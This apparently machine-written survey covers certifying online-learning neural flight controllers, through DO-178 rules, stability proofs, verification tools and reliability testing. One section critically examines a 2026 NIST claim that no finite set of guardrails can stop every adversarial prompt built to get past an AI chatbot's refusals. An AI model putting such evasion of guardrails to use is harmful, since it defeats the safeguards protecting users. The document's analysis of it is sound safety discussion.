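There is a fairly strong case for treating the weights of an online learning network as data. The code on board does not change during the flight. Only the values in memory change, as they do in every program. An autopilot's altitude reading, for example, changes constantly without requiring a new certificate. If weights are treated the same way, developers can write requirements for the learning rule, trace them to the code, test the code with full coverage, and produce every document that DO-178B requires.

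*Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* (Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues, University of York, 2007) accepts much of this argument but rejects its conclusion. It describes the network's "engine" as a deterministic interpreter for learned rules and agrees that a developer could build it to Level A. But without evidence about the learned rules, nobody would know what the controller would do. The developer would have verified the implementation without validating the behaviour. The comparison with altitude fails because requirements can state what an autopilot should do at each altitude, while the requirement for a weight may state only that the program must multiply by it.

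DO-178C allows a more exact test of the claim because it added rules for "parameter data items", which are data, such as configuration tables, that affect how a program behaves and that developers can keep in a separate file. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, the requirements should specify the structure of such data, the attributes of each element and, where applicable, its value. The developer must show that the file is correct and complete, identify it in the project's records, and be able to regenerate it from archived material.

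A frozen network fits these rules quite well, because its weights can be stored in a file that does not change. An online learning network fits them only at the start, because the developer can put the starting weights and their permitted ranges into a file, but the first update makes the stored values out of date. Regenerating the later weights would require the learning history of a flight that has not yet happened. The developer could instead treat the weights as ordinary variables, which would avoid the rules for parameter files. However, the requirements would then have to cover the program's behaviour for every value the weights might take, and nobody knows how to write such requirements.

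Jacklin agrees that a developer can produce all the documents, but objects that DO-178B gives no metrics for judging whether the plans in them are adequate. The FAA and a designated engineering representative, the engineer who works out the certification process with the agency, have to make that judgement. They would have no earlier case for comparison, because the FAA had never certified an adaptive controller.

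This reply is weaker than it first appears, because DO-178B does not give a formula for judging the plans for a conventional autopilot either. Engineers rely on experience there too, and the lack of precedent would have counted against the first example of any new technology. More generally, Rushby (2009) argues in the paper *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* that standards work well in conservative fields because they can incorporate lessons from earlier systems, and seem likely to work less well where innovation outpaces that experience.

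Structural coverage, a numerical check in DO-178B on whether testing is complete, strengthens Jacklin's objection. A high score is informative for most software, but a learning controller can reach 100 per cent after a few tests that reveal little about what it will learn. The developers Jacklin cites may well be right that they can satisfy the guidelines as written, but doing so would give a certifier much less assurance than it does for a conventional controller.

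### Moving part of the argument from the software to the aircraft

In slides titled *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby distinguishes ensuring that the control algorithm is safe from ensuring that its implementation is correct. DO-178B deals with the implementation. The gain example shows why judging the algorithm's safety requires knowledge of the aircraft. Let b be the effect of the control surfaces, with b = 1 for a healthy aircraft, so that each step multiplies the error by (1 − bg). If damage halves b to 0.5, a learned gain of g = 2.1 leaves only 5 per cent of the error, with its sign reversed, after one step. In a healthy aircraft, the same gain makes the error 10 per cent larger at every step and nearly seven times larger after 20 steps, so inspecting the software alone cannot show whether 2.1 is safe.

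Certification already has a place for such an argument. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that authorities certify aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. Other industry documents cover the development of the whole system (ARP-4754A) and its safety assessment (ARP-4761). Wilkinson and colleagues note that DO-178 assumes these earlier stages have supplied correct and complete requirements. They argue that most of the difficulty with an adaptive system lies in producing those requirements.

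As an example, they chose a flight controller that calculates new parameters on board but keeps its current ones until a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected failure. They required its parameters to stay within ranges that guarantee stability and its control error to shrink to approximately zero. In appendix C of their report, they considered what each DO-178 objective was for, why learning made it harder for this controller to meet, and what might help.

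| Objectives | Difficulty for the example controller | Suggested help |
|---|---|---|
| Develop requirements and code | Stability may get lost as engineers divide system requirements into smaller ones | Reuse the system's mathematical models as software requirements |
| Show that the software suits its computer | Worst-case memory use and running time are harder to establish | Set limits on resources and monitor them in operation |
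| Test the finished program | Tests cannot reach every learned state | Add formal analysis and simulation |
| Write correct test procedures | Expected results are hard to predict | Use formal methods to derive them |
| Achieve structural coverage | Coverage does not measure the learned states examined | Develop a new measure |
| Follow coding standards, separate programs, explain test results | Possibly none | None needed |

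The appendix identifies difficulties that Jacklin does not. He marks the traceability document as no harder for an adaptive system, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that reviewers could use the traces to show that no unintended behaviour exists. They asked whether the purpose of each objective could be met, which is a harder test than whether a developer can produce the document. But some of their difficulties would hardly affect the F-15's networks. These have 23 weights and repeat the same short calculation at every step, so their memory use and running time should be easy to bound. Both would be harder to bound in a network that adds units during flight.

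Testing would be more manageable if engineers could sort the learned states into equivalence classes. With ordinary inputs, a tester assumes that all altitudes between two thresholds will have the same effect and tries only a few of them. But nearby learned states can behave differently. In the healthy aircraft above, the error dies away with a gain of 1.9 and grows with a gain of 2.1. The boundary is easy to find for one gain but much harder to find for 23 interacting weights. Wilkinson and colleagues list a way of sorting learned states among the techniques that nobody yet had.

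They propose setting safety objectives for the whole system first, then turning them into requirements that work under DO-178C. The learning must be stable and converge, both in the analysis beforehand and during operation. The adaptive part must take control only when appropriate, must not jolt the aircraft as it switches on or off, and must not learn from noise. Engineers can derive requirements from these objectives, such as a maximum size for each weight and a fallback if a weight exceeds it. A tester can check such a limit against a clear pass criterion, and a reviewer can trace it to a few lines of code. The F-15 already had weight limits and dead zones that served similar purposes.

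Alexander and colleagues suggest another way to set a pass mark, by comparing the adaptive controller with a conventional one. In normal flight, and in abnormal conditions that the conventional controller can handle safely, the two should behave alike within limits that matter for safety. The adaptive controller should also remain safe in some conditions where the conventional one would not. The first requirement gives testers something definite to measure. For the second, Alexander's team proposes simulating hypothetical kinds of damage, which again requires a list.

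Wilkinson and colleagues thought their approach required no major change to the regulatory framework, provided certifiers relied more on analysis and less on testing. DO-178C makes this easier than DO-178B did, because its supplements cover formal methods and model-based development. But Wilkinson and colleagues' evidence comes from applying the approach on paper to a single hypothetical controller. They ran short of resources before completing the table, could not decide whether some objectives posed special difficulties, and recommended trying the method on a real adaptive system.

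Their example also benefits from limits and a fallback, which may not be available where learning would be most useful. The F-15's damage was simulated, so the conventional controller could still fly the aircraft if the networks failed. After real damage, the conventional controller may be unable to fly the aircraft. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that setting safe bounds or providing a backup may be infeasible for controllers that adjust their own gains directly, as the F-15's did. Approval might then depend entirely on analysis done before the aircraft entered service.

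## What mathematical proof can and cannot guarantee

A mathematical proof can cover every course that learning might take, which no programme of tests can. But it applies to a mathematical description of the aircraft, so its value for the real aircraft depends on how accurate that description is. Control theorists prove by hand that a learning rule keeps a system stable. Computer scientists have built programs that search for proofs, mostly for networks with frozen weights.

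### A stability proof for a single weight

Let x be an unwanted roll rate that a controller has to bring to zero. Suppose it changes according to

dx/dt = θx + u

where u is the controller's command and θ is a number that damage has altered and nobody on board knows. When θ is positive, the roll rate grows unless the controller acts. The controller uses

u = −kx − θ̂x

where k is a fixed gain and θ̂ ("theta hat") is a learned weight. Together the two equations give dx/dt = (θ − k − θ̂)x, so the roll dies away once k + θ̂ exceeds θ. The learning rule is

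dθ̂/dt = γx²

where γ sets the speed of learning. As in the F-15, the weight changes in proportion to the error times the input, and in this example x is both.

To prove that this works without knowing θ, control theorists look for a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a quantity V that is never negative, becomes large when the system is far from the desired state, and never increases as the system runs. The energy of a pendulum behaves this way, because friction drains it. For the controller above, a suitable choice is

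V = x²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

The first term measures the roll, and the second measures how far the weight is from θ. The rate of change of V is

dV/dt = x(dx/dt) − (θ − θ̂)(dθ̂/dt)/γ

Substituting the equations for dx/dt and dθ̂/dt gives

dV/dt = (θ − θ̂)x² − kx² − (θ − θ̂)x² = −kx²

The learning rule is chosen so that the terms containing the unknown θ cancel. Since V never increases, neither x nor θ̂ can grow without limit. Since V also cannot fall below zero, the total of kx² over all time cannot exceed V's initial value, so x must approach zero. This holds for every θ, every starting weight and every positive γ.

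The proof does not show that θ̂ reaches θ. Suppose θ = 2, γ = 1, the weight starts at 0, and the fixed gain k = 3 is already sufficient for stability. If the roll rate starts at 1, the weight rises to about 0.41 and stops there, because no error remains to learn from. If the roll rate starts at 3, the weight rises to about 2.16. The system is stable in both cases, but the final weight depends on the size of the disturbance.

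The proof also does not guarantee that the error stays small while the network learns. With θ = 8 and the other values unchanged, a roll rate of 1 grows to about 5.1 before the weight has adapted enough to reduce it. Raising γ to 100 limits the peak to about 1.1, so a designer has a good reason to make the network learn quickly.

### What noise and slow actuators do to the proof

The proof assumes that the sensor is exact and the control surfaces respond instantly. In a healthy aircraft with θ = 0 and k = 4, sensor noise keeps the measured roll rate x away from zero. The learning rule changes the weight at a rate of γx², which is never negative, so the weight can rise but never fall. If γ = 10 and x² averages 0.01, the weight rises by 0.1 every second throughout the flight. Control engineers call this parameter drift. The F-15's networks were also vulnerable to it, because some of their inputs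 came from the same tracking error that drove the learning.

In the equations above, drift does no harm, because a larger gain just removes the roll faster. Real control surfaces take time to move. Suppose the command passes through two lags in a row, each of which completes about 63 per cent of a change in 0.05 seconds. If K stands for the total gain k + θ̂, the roll rate now obeys

0.0025 d³x/dt³ + 0.1 d²x/dt² + dx/dt + Kx = 0

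An equation of this form, with positive coefficients, is stable only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here, 0.1 × 1 must exceed 0.0025K, so K must be below 40. When K is 40, the aircraft rolls back and forth about three times a second. At that frequency, the lags and the aircraft's own response delay each correction by half a cycle, so the correction pushes the aircraft in the direction it is already moving.

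With k = 4, the weight has to drift to 36 before the aircraft becomes unstable, which takes six minutes at 0.1 per second. Until then, the pilot might notice nothing wrong. The Lyapunov proof is correct, but its equations leave out the actuators. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe this slow instability as a new phenomenon, absent from feedback systems with fixed parameters.

The usual remedy is a damping term that pulls the weight back towards zero:

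dθ̂/dt = γx² − σθ̂

With σ = 0.1 and the same noise, the weight levels off at 1, far below the danger point. But the damping also opposes useful learning. If damage raises θ to 5, the controller needs a weight of at least 1, and only a continuing error can keep the damping from pulling the weight lower. The roll rate then settles at 0.1 instead of zero, even with a perfect sensor. The damping also weakens the proof. V falls only while the errors are large, so the proof guarantees only that they stay within a bound. That bound depends on θ, which is unknown, so a designer has to assume a worst case for the damage.

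The F-15's rule lessens this conflict because its pull falls to zero as the error does. Its dead zones also keep small errors from causing drift, but leave those errors uncorrected.

### Persistent excitation

A network can learn the correct weights only if its inputs vary enough to distinguish those weights from wrong ones. Control theorists call this condition persistent excitation. For a network with several inputs, the condition requires a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every linear combination of the inputs whose squared coefficients add up to 1, the integral of the combination's square over any T seconds is at least α.

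Jacklin's two accelerometers, described in the previous section, fail this test because the first reading minus the second is always zero. If the inputs satisfy the condition and the equations describe the aircraft exactly, standard theorems show that the weights converge to their true values and that the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in each window.

Good control tends to remove the excitation. In the one-weight example, the input is the roll rate, which dies out as the controller succeeds. A pilot could keep the aircraft moving by working the stick, but that may not be enough. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues warn in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* that engineers often wrongly assume it is. The theorem concerns the signals inside the learning rule, which include the aircraft's actual motion. Persistent excitation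 in the commands alone does not guarantee the same rate of convergence from every starting point.

In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari (2010) found a practical example in flight control models from NASA. One of the learning methods, recursive least squares, uses a series of measurements to estimate how a damaged aircraft behaves. If the true parameters are 1 and 1, the estimates start at 0 and 0, and every pair of inputs has the form (a, −a), then the true output is always a − a = 0. The estimates also predict 0, so the error is always zero and the estimates never change.

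Tiwari ran a five-parameter version of this case, and the estimates stayed at their starting values. When he varied the inputs by 0.1 per cent, the method did learn, but the estimates were still 10 per cent off after 10,000 steps. The NASA models were producing almost exactly this kind of data. Multiplying the measurements by a large factor sped up the learning and improved the simulated flight. The attempt to prove convergence did not produce a proof, but it exposed a weakness in the design. Some of the F-15's weights also failed to settle, as the section on flight tests describes.

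### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had stability proofs for several adaptive algorithms. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that those proofs guaranteed little once the controlled system differed slightly from the mathematical model of it. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and its effect. Real systems have extra lags at high frequencies that no designer knows completely.

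Their best-known example is a controller designed for a system with one lag, 2/(s + 1) in engineers' notation. They gave the simulated system an additional factor

229 / (s² + 30s + 229)

which behaves almost exactly like two further lags of 1/15 of a second each, much like the actuators in the example above. These lags are well damped and do not oscillate by themselves. A fixed feedback gain would keep the complete system stable up to about 17, and the adaptive controller started with a gain of only 0.65.

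Rohrs and colleagues first sent the system a command that swung back and forth at 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half times a second. At that frequency, the system's response lags half a cycle behind the command. The output and the learned gains grew steadily until the system became unstable. With a command at 8 radians per second, they saw no instability.

A second set of runs was more worrying because it needed no unusual command. The researchers held the command constant and added a disturbance of size 0.5 at 8 radians per second. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, but one gain kept drifting until the controller became unstable. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect. A smaller disturbance only delayed the instability. The delay was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so halving the disturbance made the delay four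 times as long. The one-weight controller behaves the same way because its weight rises in proportion to x².

They concluded that, unless someone fixed this reaction to disturbances, the existing algorithms were not "serious practical alternatives" to other methods of control. This does not rule out every learning controller, because the algorithms they tested had unlimited weights, while the F-15's had dead zones, a damping term and hard limits, all of which restrict drift. But each of these additions changes the learning rule, so the original proofs no longer apply.

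The IFCS team tried to prove the F-15's controller stable using Lyapunov methods, but Burken and Larson (2009) report in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that the attempt "was not conclusive". They do not explain why, but the networks' time lag, their separate dead zones and the pilot's reactions all made the aircraft different from the textbook case. The team based its verification on limiting the signals that the learning computer could send to the flight computers, which does not require a proof about the learning.

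### What a verifier proves about a frozen network

A program that verifies a neural network tries to show that every input in a given range produces an acceptable output. Consider a network with one input that computes

y = relu(x) + w · relu(−x)

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function is one of the commonest building blocks of modern networks. Suppose w = 1 and the requirement is that y must not exceed 6 for any x between −5 and 3. Tests can try only some of these inputs. A verifier instead carries the whole range through the network. It finds that relu(x) is at most 3 and relu(−x) is at most 5, so y is at most 8.

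That answer is too cautious, because the two terms cannot both be large for the same x. The verifier splits the range at zero. For negative inputs y is at most 5, and for positive inputs at most 3, so the requirement holds for every input in the range. Larger networks can need hundreds of splits, which take up most of the computing time.

If learning then raises w to 1.3, an input of −5 gives 6.5 and breaks the requirement. The proof, though correct, covered only the old weight. A verifier can allow for some learning by letting the weight vary too. Since 1.2 × 5 = 6, the requirement holds as long as w stays between 0 and 1.2.

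For the F-15's networks, such a check would be trivial. Each output is a weighted sum, so an engineer who knows the ranges of the weights and inputs can find the largest possible output with a few multiplications. But this would show only that the correction stays within a limit. The one-weight controller with slow actuators becomes unstable at an ordinary gain of 40, and an engineer can't discover this from the network alone, so a proof about safety in flight has to include the aircraft.

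### Machine-checked proofs about an adaptive controller

Tiwari, a computer scientist at SRI International, attempted such a proof for a controller in the same family as the F-15's. He treated the learning rule, the conventional controller and the damaged aircraft as one set of equations, then had a program search for a Lyapunov-like function. There are infinitely many possible functions, so he limited the search to those that fit a template with a few unknown numbers, an approach he calls bounded verification.

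For the one-weight controller, a template might be V = x²/2 + c(θ − θ̂)², with c unknown. Its rate of change is (1 − 2cγ)(θ − θ̂)x² − kx². Unless 1 − 2cγ is zero, some value of θ̂ makes this expression positive, so the program would return c = 1/(2γ), which gives the same function as before. Someone else can check the resulting formula independently. If the program finds no suitable number, the system may still be stable, because a different template might work.

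Tiwari's first proof assumes that the network's correction never differs from the effect of the damage by more than 1. Under that assumption, the gap between the desired and actual rotation rates always returns to 1 or less, whatever the damage and the weights, though it may exceed 1 in between. The bound is also loose. In his simulations of one case of wing damage, the rotation rates themselves stayed within about 0.2 even without adaptation. More seriously, a certifier would want to know whether the network approximates the damage well, which this proof assumes.

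A second proof drops the assumption. Tiwari reports that, in the limit, the squared tracking error always returns to 5 per cent or less of the squared approximation error. He first tried to prove that this happens within a finite time, but the program found no numbers that worked.

Only the third proof deals with the learning rule. It shows that the weights stay bounded as long as the damage and the network's basis functions do not change. The basis functions are the quantities that the weights multiply, such as rotation rates and control positions. Tiwari considers fixed damage a reasonable assumption but calls fixed basis functions a strong one. An aircraft's rotation rates change continually while it is manoeuvring or recovering from a failure, so the proof does not cover the situation the network is meant to handle.

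He also reports that automated verifiers sometimes could not handle models with five variables. The algebra program he used could in theory settle any formula of this kind but was unreliable in practice.

### Checking the code in parts

Proofs about equations also miss errors in the program. In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) examined code generated from an IFCS design model that researchers had used in 2001 to study neural networks. The three planted no faults in it and did not know whether it had any.

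The team varied 11 settings, eight in the conventional controller and three learning gains, dividing each setting into five ranges. Trying every combination would have taken about 49 million runs. They chose 487 runs that together covered every combination of ranges for any three settings, and simulated ten seconds of flight for each. Slightly more than half failed because an output became "not a number", the value a computer records when a calculation has no valid result. A data-mining program linked the failures to a high gain in the roll controller, but failures also occurred throughout the rest of that gain's range, so the team could not identify a safe range.

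They then tried a model checker, a program that systematically explores the possible states of software. It ran out of memory during its first pass through the complete control loop, while the networks were learning. With the networks removed, it completed the loop several times before running out of memory, and none of the 487 simulations failed. This suggested that a network was at fault.

The team recorded the roll network's inputs and outputs until they found valid inputs that produced an invalid output. They gave the model checker those inputs and the code for that network alone, which was small enough to analyse. The checker traced the fault to an exponential function whose input was not checked for size. Exponentials grow so quickly that even a moderately large input can produce a result too large for a computer to store. Limiting the input removed the failures.

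The method is useful because simulation alone could not show the cause, and the model checker alone could not handle the whole system. The work led to a repaired bug but did not prove that the controller was safe. Thompson and colleagues say that the simulation part of their method cannot guarantee safety, and they did not have the original requirements to check the design against.

### Keeping a proof valid as the weights change

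One way to keep a proof about a network valid as its weights change is to allow only changes that preserve the proof. In *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* (2004), Mili, Jiang and colleagues proposed a framework that draws on refinement, an idea from software theory. One program refines another if it meets every specification that the other meets. In the relu example, lowering w from 1 to 0.9 preserves the upper limit of 6, but raising it to 1.3 does not. If the network after each learning step refined the one before, an initial proof would remain valid indefinitely. This condition is hard to meet because a step that reduces the error for one input often increases it for another. Mili and colleagues reported only preliminary results on neural networks.

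Another solution is to repeat the proof after each update, fast enough to keep up. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, tested this on a four-layer network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The network predicted a person's movements, and the verifier had to prove that the predicted speeds and accelerations stayed within reasonable limits. Starting from scratch took 11.55 seconds on average. Reusing the previous splits cut this to 3.9 seconds, and letting each weight vary within a small range, as in the relu example, cut it to 0.434 seconds. When only the last layer learned, verification took 0.121 seconds.

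With or without the faster methods, the verifier found a proof for about 93 per cent of sampled inputs and reached no conclusion on the rest. Even 0.434 seconds is about 35 learning steps on the F-15, though the F-15's networks are much smaller and would take far less time to verify. The speed also depends on the network learning slowly. When the weights change quickly, they soon leave the verified range and the verifier has to start again. A controller learns fastest just after a failure. If a check fails, Wei and Liu would stop using the network and repair it, but they leave the repair to future work.

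In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) used the proof to guide retraining. After verifying a network, they stored the range of values that the proof allowed for each neuron. During retraining, they added examples from the verified input ranges and penalised changes that would take neurons outside their stored ranges. If a property still failed, the program relaxed the stored ranges where it could and adjusted the weights to restore the property.

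They tried this on 42 versions of a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The verified property was that the network would never give the advisory "no conflict" in a narrow range of encounters. They also retrained two networks that recognise images and one that predicts income. The verified properties were that small changes to each of 25 chosen pictures would not alter an image network's answer, and that changing a person's recorded gender would not alter the income network's prediction.

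| Network | Properties kept by ordinary retraining | Properties kept by certified retraining | Accuracy before | Accuracy after ordinary retraining | Accuracy after certified retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (42 networks) | 37 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 89.6% | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 98.8% | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| Photographs of objects | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 65.3% | 37.0% | 33.0% |
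| Income | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 84.8% | 81.9% | 82.6% |

The method preserved every property and added little time. Retraining the digit network took 73 seconds instead of 72. But preserving the properties did not keep the network accurate in a longer experiment, in which Pham and Sun taught a network two digits at a time, retraining it four times. All 25 properties still held, but accuracy fell from 100 to 34.2 per cent. The final network recognised none of the digits from 2 to 7, because the certificates covered only pictures of 0 and 1. Mixing in a fifth of the old training data raised the final accuracy to 89.5 per cent, but a controller learning in flight might lack the storage for such data and the time for a minute of retraining.

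A proof can also cover only the next few seconds. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) studies barrier functions, which serve a similar purpose to Lyapunov functions. A barrier function is zero or positive at every permitted starting state and negative at every unsafe one, and the system must never be able to move from a state where the function is zero or positive to one where it is negative. The function may itself be a neural network, and then someone has to prove that it has these properties.

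In an example where one satellite approaches another, proving the properties in advance took 50 seconds for a barrier network with two hidden layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For eight layers of 16 neurons, the verifier had not finished after two hours. An alternative method calculates all the states the satellite could reach within a chosen time and checks only that region. Doing this for up to 20 seconds ahead took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 milliseconds between control commands.

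The program found more problems when it looked further ahead. For a 16-layer barrier network already known to be faulty, it warned in 5 of 323 runs when it looked four seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. It may warn too late if the satellite is already near the edge of the safe region.

The program needs only the limits on the controller's commands, not a description of how the controller works, so in principle the controller could keep learning without invalidating the check. But the program also needs a model of how the vehicle responds to commands, and nobody has such a model for a damaged aircraft. A warning is also useful only if there is a safe controller to switch to, and the same is true for monitors that watch for signs of trouble without proving anything.

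### The NIST proof of 2026

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that make a system such as a chatbot refuse harmful requests, and an adversarial prompt is a request worded to get past them. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, appeared in May in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026). NIST presents it as a reason to replace one-time security checks with continuous monitoring, so readers might think it settles the question for learning controllers as well.

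The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. Vassilev considers a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if given a valid proof. The statement he uses is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks and n is a large number. This is true of infinitely many prompts, since only finitely many algorithms have length n or less and each outputs at most one prompt.

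A program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof, for some x, that no program of n bits or fewer can output x, and then output that x. If this program takes 1,000 bits plus the space needed to write down n, it takes only 1,020 bits when n is a million. It would then output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept such a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

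The unprovable statement therefore concerns the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt gets past a filter. The theorem does not imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. A filter that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no prompt could evade it, and the theorem would still hold. Nor does the theorem establish NIST's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover quickly, though that advice may well be sensible, since attackers do keep finding ways past guardrails.

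The result does not extend to the problem of learning controllers. It does not concern stability or weights that change in use, and it applies equally to a frozen network. Vassilev argues that it covers every type of AI because all of them rely on computation, and in that sense there must be unprovable truths about the F-15's programs too. But an incompleteness theorem shows only that some statements have no proof, not that any particular safety property is among them. The one-weight controller has a stability proof a few lines long. It fails on a real aircraft because its equations leave out sensor noise and actuator lags, not because some true statements cannot be proved.

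## Simulation and statistical testing

A test on the real aircraft includes the sensor noise and actuator lags that a proof may leave out, but it covers only the flights actually flown. Simulation can cover far more flights, but like a proof, it relies on a mathematical model. Engineers use both to look for failures and, if they find none, to estimate how often failures are likely to occur. This estimate is hard to make for any critical software, and online learning makes it harder.

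### How many hours without a failure

Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that a program's faults are present from the start, but the inputs that trigger them arrive at unpredictable times. If the failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the probability of running for n hours without a failure is e^(−λn), which is about 5 per cent when λn is 3. A program with a rate above 3/n would therefore run for n hours without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time, so testers who see no failure in n hours can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n per hour.

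After 300 hours of testing without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one per 100 hours. A target of one failure per billion hours requires three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli used an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers would wait on average more than a million years for a first failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They concluded that developers must either accept much lower reliability targets or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment.

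Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Redundancy does not avoid the problem. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together only once in ten billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that if the true rate of joint failures were one in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal any. In an experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Two learning programs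 in one aircraft would also learn from the same flight, which is another reason to expect them to fail together.

A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 computers could complete three billion flight hours in about four months. But this would measure only the simulated aircraft's failure rate. The one-weight controller in the previous section would pass every test in a simulator that left out actuator lags, but would become unstable within minutes in one that included them. To claim the same failure rate for the real aircraft, engineers would need evidence from real flights that errors in the simulator almost never matter.

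### When the tested program keeps changing

The 3/n rule also requires the failure rate to stay constant during the test and afterwards. The one-weight controller, for example, becomes unstable after six minutes of drift. If testers made 10,000 five-minute flights, resetting the weight before each one, and saw no failure in the 833 hours, the rule would put the failure rate below about one per 280 hours. But a seven-minute flight in the same conditions would fail. The tests would miss this because they covered only the first five minutes of learning.

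Butler and Finelli say in a footnote that if the failure rate changes during a mission, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment, each time starting the system in a random state appropriate to that moment. To test an online learning network's second hour of flight, testers would therefore need to know which weights the first hour is likely to produce.

Hours flown with earlier weights can still count as evidence if someone shows that learning does not make the network less safe. Engineers face a similar problem when they repair ordinary software and want to use test results from the old version. Reliability growth models use those results by fitting a trend to the failure rates of successive versions. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Even if that trend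 continued, reaching their target would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing. Engineers also have less reason to expect improvement from a learning step than from a repair, because a repair is meant to remove a known fault, while a learning step may make the network worse in other situations.

If the program resets its weights before each take-off, testers can apply the rule to whole flights instead of hours. After n representative flights without a failure, the chance of failure per flight is below 3/n. If the weights carry over, a year of testing on 1,000 aircraft gives 1,000 one-year learning histories but no direct evidence about the second year.

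A representative sample also has to cover the order of the inputs. Even if a pilot had only three stick positions and changed between them at most once a second, flying every possible 20-second sequence would take about 2,200 years.

### Looking for unsafe settings

Researchers can't test every case, so they have looked for ways to learn more from each run. *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation* (He, Lee and Davies, 2012) reports 967 runs of an early simulator of the F-15 controller, each lasting up to 20 seconds. The researchers varied 11 settings, including the learning rates of the three networks, and the simulated aircraft became unstable in 569 runs. They chose the settings to cover wide ranges, and the prototype could not always stabilise the aircraft, so this result does not estimate how often the F-15 would have failed.

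They used the runs to build a statistical emulator, a fast approximation that predicts what the simulator would do with untried settings. The emulator used Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method that treats the simulator as an unknown function. It predicts an output from the results at nearby settings and attaches an uncertainty, which is larger where nearby runs are few. An ordinary Gaussian process works best if the output changes smoothly, but a small change in the controller's settings can make a stable flight unstable. The team therefore used a version that divides the settings into regions and fits each region separately.

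They fitted the emulator to 867 runs and tested it on the other 100. It missed 3 of the 62 failures and raised false alarms on 8 of the 38 successes. A model fitted only to failures predicted the time of failure to within about a third of a second on average. These results are good for deciding where to simulate next but much too weak for approving a design, because 3 of the 33 runs that the emulator predicted would succeed (9 per cent) failed.

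The emulator's results also don't show why a run failed. Failed runs typically ended in numerical problems after a variable became too large, according to a dissertation from the same project, *Variable-length Functional Output Prediction and Boundary Detection for an Adaptive Flight Control* (He, 2012). The unchecked exponential that Thompson and colleagues found in a related model could produce the same symptom. An engineer would need to look inside the program to tell a coding error from a learning rule that cannot control the aircraft.

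The dissertation also describes a way to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. For comparison, Yuning He first ran a full grid of five settings with eight values each, and 24,776 of the 32,768 runs failed. An equally fine grid for all 11 settings would need about 8.6 billion runs. The new method started with 1,000 runs and then added 5,000 more, mostly near the boundary predicted by its current model. It fitted a curved surface to 485 of the points nearest the boundary, and part of this surface came close to the one found with the full grid.

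The saving depended partly on prior knowledge, because an expert has to supply a list of likely shapes for the boundary. The method also had trouble with small unsafe regions. In an artificial test with five settings, the program could not estimate the boundaries reasonably when failures made up less than 2 per cent of the points. This is a serious limitation for certification, since a controller close to approval should have only small unsafe regions left. The dissertation gives an example from ordinary software, in which six F-22 fighters flying to Japan had multiple computer crashes as they crossed the 180th meridian. Randomly chosen test positions would probably all have missed that line.

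Another approach is to study the weights themselves. Broderick (2005), in *Adaptive verification for an on-line learning neural-based flight control system*, proposed running simulated test flights with the type of network used on the F-15 and analysing the resulting weights statistically. Broderick would then use the statistics to analyse the network's complexity and to try to extract readable rules from it. Broderick argued that earlier work had applied linear methods to a nonlinear problem. The paper reported on a partly completed dissertation and left it to future work to show that the weights were stable and would converge.

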